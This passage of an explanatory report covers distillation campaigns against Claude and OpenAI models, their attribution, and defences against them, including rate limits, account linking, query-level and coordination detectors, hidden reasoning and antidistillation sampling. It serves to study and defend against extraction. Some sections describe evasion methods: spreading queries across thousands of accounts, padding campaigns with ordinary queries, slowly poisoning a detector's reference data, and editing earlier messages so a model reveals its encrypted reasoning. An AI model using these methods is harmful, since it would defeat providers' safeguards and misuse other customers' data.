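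| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three in February, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. The September counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

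In a June letter, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of the campaign, reporting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the September report's, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

Some of the September traffic came from people who didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. According to the report, DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who used certain programming tools.

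The main worry in the audits of resellers was that customers would get a weaker model than they had paid for. In this case, customers probably got a stronger one, but their data went to a company they hadn't chosen. The relayed requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance records from the Chinese city of Chengdu.

The hospital could be exposed in the same way if it bought access through a reseller. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which intermediaries had recorded, from data vendors. A hospital that sends staff questions through an unknown intermediary should assume somebody may store and sell those questions.

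The attack on OpenAI was much smaller than Alibaba's campaign, which peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, but it targeted hidden reasoning, which is worth more per exchange than ordinary answers. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company stopped the operation.

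### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA (which gathers electronic intelligence), CISA (which handles civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI, backed these accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

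The advisory's account of DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and released R1 in early 2025. But the twelve include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, so neither can have been used to train R1, which came out in January. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out in February 2025, after R1.

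The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025. Some of the later teacher models could then have contributed, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside a period that ended in mid-2025, so either the period or the list is wrong.

The section on Moonshot oddly includes gpt-oss-20b in its list of distilled models. OpenAI published that model's weights under a permissive licence, so distilling it is authorised by the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

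These mistakes suggest that the agencies were careless in matching teachers to students, which makes the advisory's claims about which model trained which less reliable, though it doesn't show that the campaigns never happened. The advisory's boldest conclusion, that distillation is the core of these companies' development and not just a supplement to it, also calls for caution. NSA, CISA and FBI infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but finding out how much it helped would require comparing models trained with and without it.

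### Who was behind the campaigns

A provider can count the requests in its own logs, so there is little reason to doubt that extraction took place on a very large scale. Establishing who sent the requests is harder, because the accounts were in false names and the traffic came through proxy services that serve many customers at once. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying a proxy network doesn't identify the company behind a particular request.

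Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and outlines the evidence for them. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and the accounts' infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

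Evidence of this kind could settle the matter, but outsiders have only a description of it. The September report includes domain names and a network address for an unrelated operation that ran dating apps, but its section on distillation has no comparable details. There are good reasons to withhold them, because publishing them would show the operators what to change and might identify innocent customers whose keys had been stolen.

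OpenAI has published less. It attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and says it is unclear whether the rest is related. Johnson notes that the company cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and, when asked, declined to share more "for security reasons". The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports some outside evidence from eight researchers at seven institutions, who described a way of obtaining hidden reasoning and implicated both Kimi and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

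The accused companies have said very little. CyberScoop got no reply from Moonshot before publishing its article on the accusations about Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in mid-July. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Alibaba had not responded to them either. This silence doesn't show whether the accusations are true, because a company may keep quiet on a lawyer's advice.

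US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

The reply is a fair point against the idea that Fable's answers were the foundation of K3, because two weeks is far too short for pretraining. But it could be long enough for a last round of fine-tuning, and the reply doesn't address the accusation about older models. The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot began in May, and Anthropic's account of that campaign mostly concerns Claude Opus. OpenAI's evidence does little to explain K3, because the July activity peaked more than a week after K3's release.

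Comparing weights, which can identify the model a fine-tune was built from, can't settle whether Kimi was distilled from Claude, because a distilled model learns from its teacher's outputs and doesn't inherit its weights. Outsiders couldn't make the comparison anyway, since Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights but Claude's are secret.

Based on the published evidence, most of the named companies probably took part in some form. The evidence is much weaker on how much of Kimi's or Qwen's ability came from Claude. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with these companies and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. The Chinese government wants those restrictions lifted and its companies free of sanctions.

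### Ordinary practice or theft

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responded on 27 July to American threats of sanctions. It said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, that the Chinese models had come out very close to the American ones, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In its reply to the joint advisory, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique through which models learn from one another.

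*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the ministry rejects the accusation while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. The two positions are awkward together but consistent, because someone can deny having done something and also maintain that there would be nothing wrong with it.

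The dispute is over whether a provider can forbid distillation. Nobody in it objects to the technique itself, which Anthropic notes developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The ministry supports its charge of double standards with the example that Chinese companies offer open-source models to everyone, including American companies. The charge is weaker than it looks, because a company that distils such a model within its licence has permission, while a company that distils Claude against Anthropic's terms of service does not.

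The ministry's better argument is that some American companies abuse a dominant position by imposing broad geographic restrictions in their terms. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so these companies could not have bought the service honestly, even for purposes other than distillation. Anthropic gives national security as its reason. How harshly someone judges the false accounts will depend on whether they think that reason justifies the restrictions or is a pretext for protecting market share.

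Several experts quoted by Shen objected to calling the practice theft of intellectual property. They said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and described the accusations as "political" and "reckless". Even if they are right about copyright, a customer who trains on a model's answers can still breach a contract that forbids it, though that is a much less dramatic charge than the "heist" one US official described.

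The strongest complaints concern conduct that would be wrong even if distillation were acceptable. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the proxy services opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and some labs passed their customers' private conversations to a third party without permission. No developer defends this as normal practice.

The hospital could face the same question on a smaller scale. Suppose it removes the patients' details from 5,000 old discharge letters, has the rented model rewrite them in a clearer style and fine-tunes its own letter-drafting model on the results. This is distillation, done under the hospital's real name and at its own expense. The provider's terms determine whether it is authorised. They may forbid using the answers to train any other model, or only a competing one. If the terms forbid it or are unclear,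 the hospital can ask the provider for written permission, or use an open-weight model with a suitable licence as the teacher.

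## Rate limits and extraction spread over many accounts

Distillation needs a large number of answers, so an obvious defence is to limit how many a customer can get. Nearly every provider has rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens that one account, key or organisation can use in a given time. These limits stop one customer from crowding out the rest. They are much less effective against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts, because each account can stay far below its limit.

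### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to b permits. Every request uses one permit, and the provider's software adds new ones at a steady rate r until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, further requests wait or fail. Programmers call these permits "tokens", but they are unrelated to the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

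An account that starts with a full bucket can send at most

b + r × T

requests in time T, which is the permits it started with plus those added since. If b is 100 and r is 50 a minute, that is 150 requests in the first minute, 3,100 in the first hour and 72,100 in the first day. The bucket's size allows a short burst but hardly matters over a day.

K accounts with separate buckets can send K × (b + r × T) requests. The total is the same whether the accounts belong to K customers or to one.

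A rate limit can cap requests, tokens or concurrent requests. A request limit is simple, but it counts a one-word question the same as a request for a 3,000-word essay. A token limit more closely tracks the provider's cost of running the model and the amount of training text a distiller can collect. It is less effective against short, valuable answers, such as the grades that DeepSeek collected from Claude. A concurrency limit caps how many requests the provider processes for an account at the same time, so the number of requests per minute depends on how long each one takes.

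The table applies all three to a campaign of 16 million answers. The limits are invented, and each answer is assumed to be 1,000 tokens long and take 30 seconds.

| Limit per account | Answers a minute | Time with one account | Time with 24,000 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 requests a minute | 50 | 222 days | 13 minutes |
| 20,000 output tokens a minute | 20 | 556 days | 33 minutes |
| 5 requests at once | 10 | 1,111 days | 67 minutes |

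A provider can apply all three limits together, and the strictest then determines how fast an account can query the model. The choice of limit makes a large difference to extraction through a single account, but very little when the extraction is spread over 24,000 accounts.

### What the accounts were for

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three companies had together obtained 16 million answers through 24,000 accounts. That averages about 667 answers per account, which a limit of 50 requests a minute would allow in about 13 minutes.

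A limit of that size wouldn't have forced anyone to open 24,000 accounts. One account could send 2.16 million requests in 30 days, so eight could finish the job within a month. The others must have served to keep each account's traffic unremarkable and to make bans less disruptive, since a new account replaced each one that Anthropic closed. Some of the traffic was also unrelated to distillation, because the proxy services that ran the accounts mixed in other customers' requests.

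Later campaigns had a similar pattern. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and those for OpenAI come from Johnson's article.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
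| Moonshot's relayed customer requests, 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Attack on OpenAI's hidden reasoning, 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

Even Alibaba's accounts averaged only about 1% of the 72,000 requests a day that a limit of 50 a minute allows.

These averages can hide very uneven use. If a tenth of the 24,000 accounts had sent nine-tenths of the queries, those 2,400 accounts would have sent 6,000 each and the rest only about 74 each. A provider could then find the busy accounts by volume alone and stop most of the campaign. But it would miss the other 21,600 accounts, and the operators could move the work to them.

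Lowering the limit for everyone would hurt honest customers first. If 400 members of the hospital's staff each ask the rented model ten questions a day through the hospital's account, that account sends 4,000 requests a day, more than four times as many as an average Alibaba account on the campaign's busiest day.

### The price of an account

A distiller's cost per answer is roughly

a + c ÷ q

where a is the price of the answer itself, c is the cost of obtaining an account, and q is the number of answers the account provides before the provider closes it. To take invented figures, suppose an answer costs 1 cent, an account costs $2 and each account provides 667 answers. Sixteen million answers would then cost $160,000, plus $48,000 for the accounts. If an account cost $50, the accounts alone would cost $1.2 million. Operators who pay with stolen cards may not bear the first cost at all,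 and then accounts are their main expense.

A per-account limit therefore makes extraction more expensive only to the extent that accounts are expensive. A low limit can also give the provider time to investigate. An account limited to 50 requests a minute can send its 667 requests in 13 minutes, probably before anyone has looked at it, while an account limited to 20 requests a day needs more than a month.

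Quotas that rise with an account's age make bans more effective but do little on their own. If new accounts could send only 20 requests a day, 24,000 of them would still collect 16 million answers in 33 days, provided they all stayed open. If the provider found and closed each account within a week, each would yield at most 140 answers, and the operators would need about 114,000 accounts to collect the same number.

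In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell American AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed. They also recommend comparing what each subscriber pays with that subscriber's usage, because some of the companies they accuse bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

Operators can get around an age-based quota by opening accounts months in advance or stealing established ones. The hospital's staff can't share 20 questions a day for months, so the provider would need a way to raise a new customer's quota early, probably after a signed contract and an identity check.

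### Identity checks

Verifying customers' identities makes accounts more expensive to obtain, but it also takes honest customers' time and reduces their privacy. Anthropic checks selectively. It can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of possible abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups.

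Selective checks spare most customers, but small error rates still affect many people. If the warning signs wrongly flagged 0.1% of ten million honest accounts, 10,000 customers would have to prove their identity to keep access. Some would be travelling, and others might have no document the system accepts.

An identity check also does little against stolen API keys, whose owners have already passed it. In a criminal case in the same Anthropic report, unrelated to distillation, attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks. Companies can also act through shell companies. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up one with no obvious connection to it. The shell company resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but offered no Chinese ones. A check of its papers might have found nothing wrong.

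### Linking accounts to one another

If a provider can show that the same operators run 5,000 accounts, it can close them all at once, and the operators lose everything they spent on them. The most direct evidence is a shared payment card, device or network address, but capable operators avoid sharing these. For example, Alibaba used a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that had disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections.

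The text of the requests can still link accounts. Alibaba's software added the same instructions to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, so anyone who noticed the repeated text could connect accounts that had nothing else in common.

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organisation before acting, so that it can close them together. But after Anthropic banned the group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

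OpenAI also closes whole networks of accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, says that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and that the number rose markedly over the summer. OpenAI says it aims to leave distillers with less material, obtained later and at a higher cost. The number of bans is weak evidence that this is working, because it rises both when detection improves and when operators open more accounts. The cost of a replacement account, or the number of answers a typical account yields before it is banned, would be more informative.

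A distiller that uses several providers may leave only part of the evidence with each. Zhipu used Claude to grade solutions to hacking exercises that it had collected from another American company's model. Anthropic's logs would contain the grading, while the solutions would be in the other company's logs. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they observe, partly because some campaigns automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

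Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a thief used the hospital's key for distillation and the provider passed the hospital's name to other providers, the hospital could lose access to several models at once. Providers that share such lists should say how strong the evidence is and give customers a way to appeal.

### Looking for extraction in the queries

Even if the operators hide every link between their accounts in the payment and network records, the provider still has the text of every query. Researchers have looked for signs of extraction in that text.

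Older detectors examine one account at a time. PRADA, a 2019 detector designed for image models, measures how far each query is from the most similar earlier one and checks whether these distances follow a bell curve, as they do in normal use. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA to text, where it flagged 51.6% of honest users and only 49.0% of attackers.

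Liu and colleagues instead examine all the traffic that arrives in a given period, whichever accounts it comes from:

1. Convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar questions have similar numbers.
2. Compare the new batch with batches of past honest queries, using the maximum mean discrepancy, the same measure that Gao and colleagues used to compare two sets of answers.
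3. Measure how much honest batches differ from one another, and raise an alarm if the new batch differs by more than 95% of them do.

The method needs no examples of attacks. In tests with 14 pairings of attack queries and normal queries, in batches of 1,500, it raised false alarms for only 0.3% of batches with no attack queries. It detected 59.0% of the batches in which attackers had sent 5% of the queries, 93.7% at a share of 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. On five of the pairings, it detected 74.4% of batches at a 5% share when each batch held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100.

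These results are good, but the test was easier than real monitoring. The honest batches came from the same pool as the reference batches, so the test did not include the changes in real users' questions over time, such as between term time and August. The method also flags a batch without identifying the accounts responsible.

### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested a range of detectors on weeks of real traffic from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. WildChat replaces each user's IP address with a code, and Khilar treated each coded address as an account. The development data contained about a million messages from 98,331 addresses between April 2023 and April 2024.

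Khilar then replaced some of the real accounts in a week with 50 simulated campaign accounts. Each sent as many queries as a typical user, so none was unusual by volume. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, drawn from sources such as MetaMathQA, a collection of generated mathematics problems. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks.

On the same weeks, Liu and colleagues' method caught 60% of the mathematics campaigns but raised false alarms in 11.6% of tests, although its threshold was meant to allow 1%. The false alarm rate in their own tests was 0.3%. The most likely reason for the difference is that what people ask changes from week to week.

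The most successful detector looks for accounts whose interests are unusual in the same way:

1. Combine the embeddings of each account's queries into a fingerprint of the topics it asks about.
2. Compare the fingerprint with all traffic from the previous four weeks. What remains is the account's deviation, meaning the ways in which it differs from ordinary use.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of deviations is in direction, ignoring their size.
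4. Find the group of accounts whose deviations agree most strongly.
5. Score how concentrated the group's queries are on a topic, and raise an alarm if the score is higher than in about 99% of past weeks.

For accounts A and B with deviations u and v, the similarity in the third step is

(u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 when the deviations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

A small example shows why it helps to ignore the size of a deviation. Suppose the only topics are mathematics and chemistry, and two campaign accounts have deviations of (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their similarity is 0.98. If the operators replace half of each account's queries with ordinary ones, the deviations shrink to (5, 1) and (5, −1), but their similarity is still 0.92. A student who asks only about chemistry has a deviation of (0, 12), and its similarity to (5, 1) is only 0.20. A detector that gave more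 weight to larger deviations would focus on the student instead of the padded accounts.

### The barrier set by ordinary users

Honest users also send coordinated requests, usually without meaning to. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. A detector that searches for the most coordinated group of accounts will always find one, even when there is no extraction campaign.

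Khilar calls the resulting limit the benign-coordination barrier. If the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the barrier B is the score that the most distinctive honest group exceeds in only 1% of weeks. The detector catches a campaign exactly when the campaign's score exceeds B, so detection depends as much on the provider's other customers as on the campaign.

Detection is severely limited if some honest group of accounts behaves exactly as the extraction campaign does. Let π be the share of weeks in which such a group appears, and α the share of honest weeks in which the provider tolerates a false alarm. A test based on queries can catch the campaign in at most α ÷ π of the weeks it runs, because it would flag the honest group just as often. If α is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of ten, the limit is 10%.

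If the campaign differs even slightly from honest use, evidence builds up. The best possible test needs on average about ln(1/α) ÷ D weeks, where D measures how different a week with the campaign looks from a week without it. At α = 1%, a D of 0.5 means about nine weeks. Halving D doubles the wait, and the distiller keeps collecting answers in the meantime.

Khilar also calculated how much a very cautious distiller could collect. In WildChat, 1.48% of ordinary queries were about mathematics. Over twelve weeks, 50 accounts sending 1,640 queries a week would send 19,680 in total, of which about 291 would concern mathematics if the accounts behaved like everyone else. If the provider had a perfect test and already knew which accounts to watch, they could add only about

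√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α)) ≈ 51

more, where p is 1.48% and n is 19,680. Real providers don't know which accounts to watch, so a distiller can do better than this in practice.

The barrier also changes over time. Khilar compared the coordination among real users with that in the same data after random shuffling. The ratio of real to shuffled was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in later weeks of the same log. A threshold copied from another company, or from a provider's own year-old records, could therefore be badly wrong.

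### Plain and padded campaigns

Repeatedly adjusting a detector on the same data tends to make its results look better than they should, so Khilar fixed all the settings and then ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The table compares the detector that ignores the size of deviations with an earlier version that accounts for size.

| Traffic added to the week | Alarm when size counts | Alarm when only direction counts |
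| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics campaign | 86% of weeks | 100% |
| Same campaign, half padded with ordinary queries | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' queries, with mathematics overrepresented | 0% | 4% |
| Honest test of a model from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Honest test of a model from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% |
| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Ignoring size makes padding much less useful to the distiller. In other versions of the experiment, the 57% figure ranged from 50% to 96%, depending on the embedding method, the random choice of campaign queries and the number of accounts in the week. These figures are imprecise because the experiment covered only 17 weeks, but the contrast with 0% is clear.

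When the size-based version raised an alarm in the development weeks, it named only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, but 94% to 100% of the accounts it named belonged to the campaign. An investigator could start from these. If the provider already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts, for instance from payment records, it could find 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts by looking for others with similar deviations. That result used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, so a real search would do somewhat worse.

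### How much a hidden campaign learns

A campaign that avoids detection by asking ordinary questions may not extract much. To measure this, Khilar used the questions and answers each campaign would have collected to train SmolLM2-360M, a small model that could initially solve only 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems.

The student's score rose by 10.4 percentage points with 3,000 queries from the plain mathematics campaign. Padding half the queries reduced the gain by 2.8 points. The campaign made from real users' queries almost always escaped detection but raised the score by only 2.2 points. The best campaign that evaded every detector used problems that another model had rewritten to sound like real users, and it raised the score by 4.4 points, or 42% of the plain campaign's gain. Only 7.9% of the rewriting model's attempts passed as real.

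The 42% is encouraging for providers but is weak evidence about a company that trains leading models. It comes from one tiny student, one subject and two training runs, with answers taken from existing datasets instead of a live teacher. Hidden campaigns gave the student between 4 and 18 more correct answers out of 400. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a student that already had the skill, behaved differently. It gained 9.8 points from only 100 mathematics queries, mostly by learning the expected answer format, and padded queries worked just as well, so hiding the campaign did not reduce the gain.

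### Too few accounts among too many

In Khilar's main experiments, campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the observed accounts. The share would be much smaller at a large provider. For example, 24,000 campaign accounts would be 0.24% of ten million active accounts.

Khilar also tested groups of 1,000 and 2,500 accounts, in which campaigns made up 0.4% to 2.5% of the accounts. No detector caught these campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. In separate tests that combined accounts from different weeks, the size-based detector's success fell from 100% to zero as the campaign's share dropped from 20% to 0.5%. The campaign accounts would still have scored above the threshold at every size, but the detector selected the wrong accounts to score. A version that scored up to 20 groups instead of one found nearly all the unpadded campaigns with ideal thresholds.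 When the threshold was set from past data, as a provider would have to set it, the false-alarm rate was 5%.

Nobody has yet shown that a provider can run this kind of detector on all its customers at once. A more promising use is to look for coordination within a smaller group, such as a few hundred accounts that opened in the same month and share a payment company. Campaign accounts might make up a large enough share of such a group to be detected.

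The detector's other serious weakness is that it responds to any coordinated change of topic, whatever the reason. Khilar simulated honest customers who used several accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics problems. The table shows how often they set off an alarm. The hospital could easily do the same if three departments put a thousand medical exam questions to the rented model before the contract was renewed. A person should therefore review an alarm before anyone closes an account.

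Patient operators can also corrupt the history the detector relies on. When a simulated campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the threshold, the direction-based detector's success fell from 98% to 32%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' method raised false alarms for 62.7% of honest batches when attack queries made up 5% of its supposedly honest reference data. Both papers recommend protecting the reference data, and Khilar suggests keeping an older frozen copy alongside the current one.

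### Relayed requests

Moonshot's relay is probably the hardest case for any detector that uses only queries. Each account sent few requests, and real Kimi customers had written them. If relayed traffic has the same pattern as direct traffic, such a detector cannot tell them apart. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and relayed traffic could differ slightly, for instance if one account carries fragments of several people's conversations. Anthropic did catch Moonshot, so such campaigns can leave other evidence.

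A provider can also look for links between accounts by interfering with their traffic. Khilar proposes slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether other accounts become busier at those times. If they do, the two groups are probably doing the same work. Because the times are random, the operators can't prepare for them, and ordinary changes in traffic are unlikely to match them.

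In simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also flagged honest teams in 82% to 98% of trials if their software switched to a backup account when the main one slowed down. Twelve weekly periods of slowing take almost three months, during which any innocent customers in the group get worse service. The method is therefore better for confirming a strong suspicion than for looking for new ones.

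To help the provider recognise it as an honest customer, the hospital should use one verified organisation account with a separate key for each department, and tell the provider before running a large test. If someone uses one department's key to send mathematics problems at 3 a.m., the hospital can revoke that key without cutting off the other departments, and it will have records to show the provider if the account is suspended.

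## Changing outputs to make copying harder

A provider that can't keep distillers out can still reduce what they learn from each answer. It can withhold the parts most useful for training, such as log-probabilities and the model's full reasoning, or alter the answers so that a model trained on them learns badly. It can also put a hidden statistical mark in the text, which doesn't hinder training but may help the provider recognise the trained model later. Honest customers get these changes too, unless the provider can tell exactly which accounts belong to distillers.

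### Withholding scores and reasoning

Early commercial APIs commonly returned log-probabilities, but many providers restricted them because of the risk of extraction, which researchers had demonstrated by recovering a model's last layer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that few deployed models still return them, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have shown customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the original.

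OpenAI tested how much a summary protects. It took one student model and trained one copy on summaries of a GPT-6 Astra-class model's reasoning and another on the full reasoning. The material came from programming and defensive security work. Both copies then received some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for correct answers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the students' scores on two security tests:

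| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the setting that allowed the students the most reasoning tokens, about 520,000 by OpenAI's weighted count. With only about 16,000, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% to 13.6%.

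OpenAI concludes that protecting the full reasoning limits how much ability a student can acquire. The scores support this, but the student trained on summaries still improved from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro with what OpenAI considers light reinforcement learning. So a company that can afford its own reinforcement learning seems to lose only part of the benefit of copying by working from summaries.

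### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

A customer's software sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back with each request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a distiller could edit the earlier messages so that Claude decrypted the reasoning and printed it. Anthropic's API now returns an error if the instructions, tools and messages before the reasoning aren't the ones that produced it. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it, so a distiller can't move saved conversations to a new account after a ban.

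OpenAI published its own defences in November 2026, after the campaign that had begun targeting its models' hidden reasoning in July. They work at several points:

- OpenAI trains the model on attacks that succeeded in the past, so that it declines to reveal its reasoning but still answers ordinary requests for an explanation.
- One classifier checks incoming requests for extraction attempts. Another checks what the model sends out, including the values it passes to external tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer.
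- If someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. It also prevents older, less protected models from reading a newer model's reasoning.
- Investigators look for groups of coordinated accounts and close them together.

To test the first three, OpenAI had six attacking models try to extract reasoning. They could change tactics in response to the target's replies but had only the information available to an outside user. Their average success rates were:

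| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If these rates applied to single requests, 16,000 attempts to get reasoning from earlier questions would have succeeded about 8,640 times against the first model and 32 times against the second. Because the model and its defences both changed, the comparison can't show which layer was responsible for the improvement. OpenAI has also begun adding some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra. The test covers only hidden reasoning, and a distiller who collects ordinary answers, grades or summaries doesn't need any of these attacks to succeed. It also doesn't measure how well the defences hold up against people who have months to find a new technique.

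日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's account doesn't say how often its defences block legitimate requests. Anthropic gives a figure of less than 0.1% for its own defences. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that its new methods have reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This estimate can include only the harvesting that Anthropic can detect.

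### Antidistillation sampling

Providers can hide reasoning, but they have to send customers an answer. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the generated text by making the model favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on them.

A model normally chooses each possible next token with some probability p. Under this method, the probability becomes proportional to

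p^(1/τ) × e^(λ × Δ)

where τ is the temperature, Δ estimates how much a student would suffer from learning the token, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the model samples normally.

The provider doesn't know which student the distiller is training, so it estimates Δ with a stand-in model. It finds the direction in which changing the stand-in's weights would increase its errors fastest, then compares two versions, one with its weights moved slightly in that direction and one with them moved slightly the opposite way. If the worse version assigns a token a higher probability than the better version does, Δ is positive, and learning that token would probably make a student worse. Both versions have to run for every token the teacher generates, which adds to the provider's costs.

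Suppose the teacher is choosing between a useful token and a harmful one, with τ at 1, λ at 0.1, and invented Δ values of 20 for the harmful token and zero for the useful one. If the harmful token's normal probability is 50%, the defence raises it to 88%. A probability of 10% rises to 45%, but one of 1% rises to only 7%. The defence therefore has most effect when the teacher gives both tokens a substantial probability.

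Libon and colleagues repeated the original experiment, in which a 7-billion-weight teacher answers school mathematics problems and a 3-billion-weight student learns from the teacher's step-by-step solutions. They focused on settings that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy, since few customers would accept a worse model. At the strongest of these settings, the teacher lost about 20% in accuracy and the student about 40%, which left the student worse than before training. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature until it lost the same amount of accuracy hardly hurt the student.

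### How the result depends on the attacker

The original experiment assumed a rather passive attacker, who asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about any such defence means little until someone specifies what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by:

- the query budget Q, the total number of requests the attacker can send
- the data budget D, the number of different questions the attacker has
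- the interface profile, meaning what the attacker can send besides a question, how the provider processes the answer, and what the API returns

Q and D differ because writing good questions takes a lot of work, while resending an existing one takes only another request. Rate limits and account bans restrict Q. Neither budget includes work on the attacker's own computers, such as cleaning the answers or training the student model, because the provider can't control it.

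The attacker in these experiments had 5,231 mathematics problems. The table shows the results for the five settings that kept the teacher above 70%. Each attacker from the second row down also deletes repeated passages.

| What the attacker does | What happens to the student |
| --- | --- |
| Asks once and trains on the raw answers | Loses up to about 40% in accuracy |
| Deletes repeated passages | Does better than before training at all five settings |
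| Also has another model delete stray tokens | Loses about as much accuracy as the teacher |
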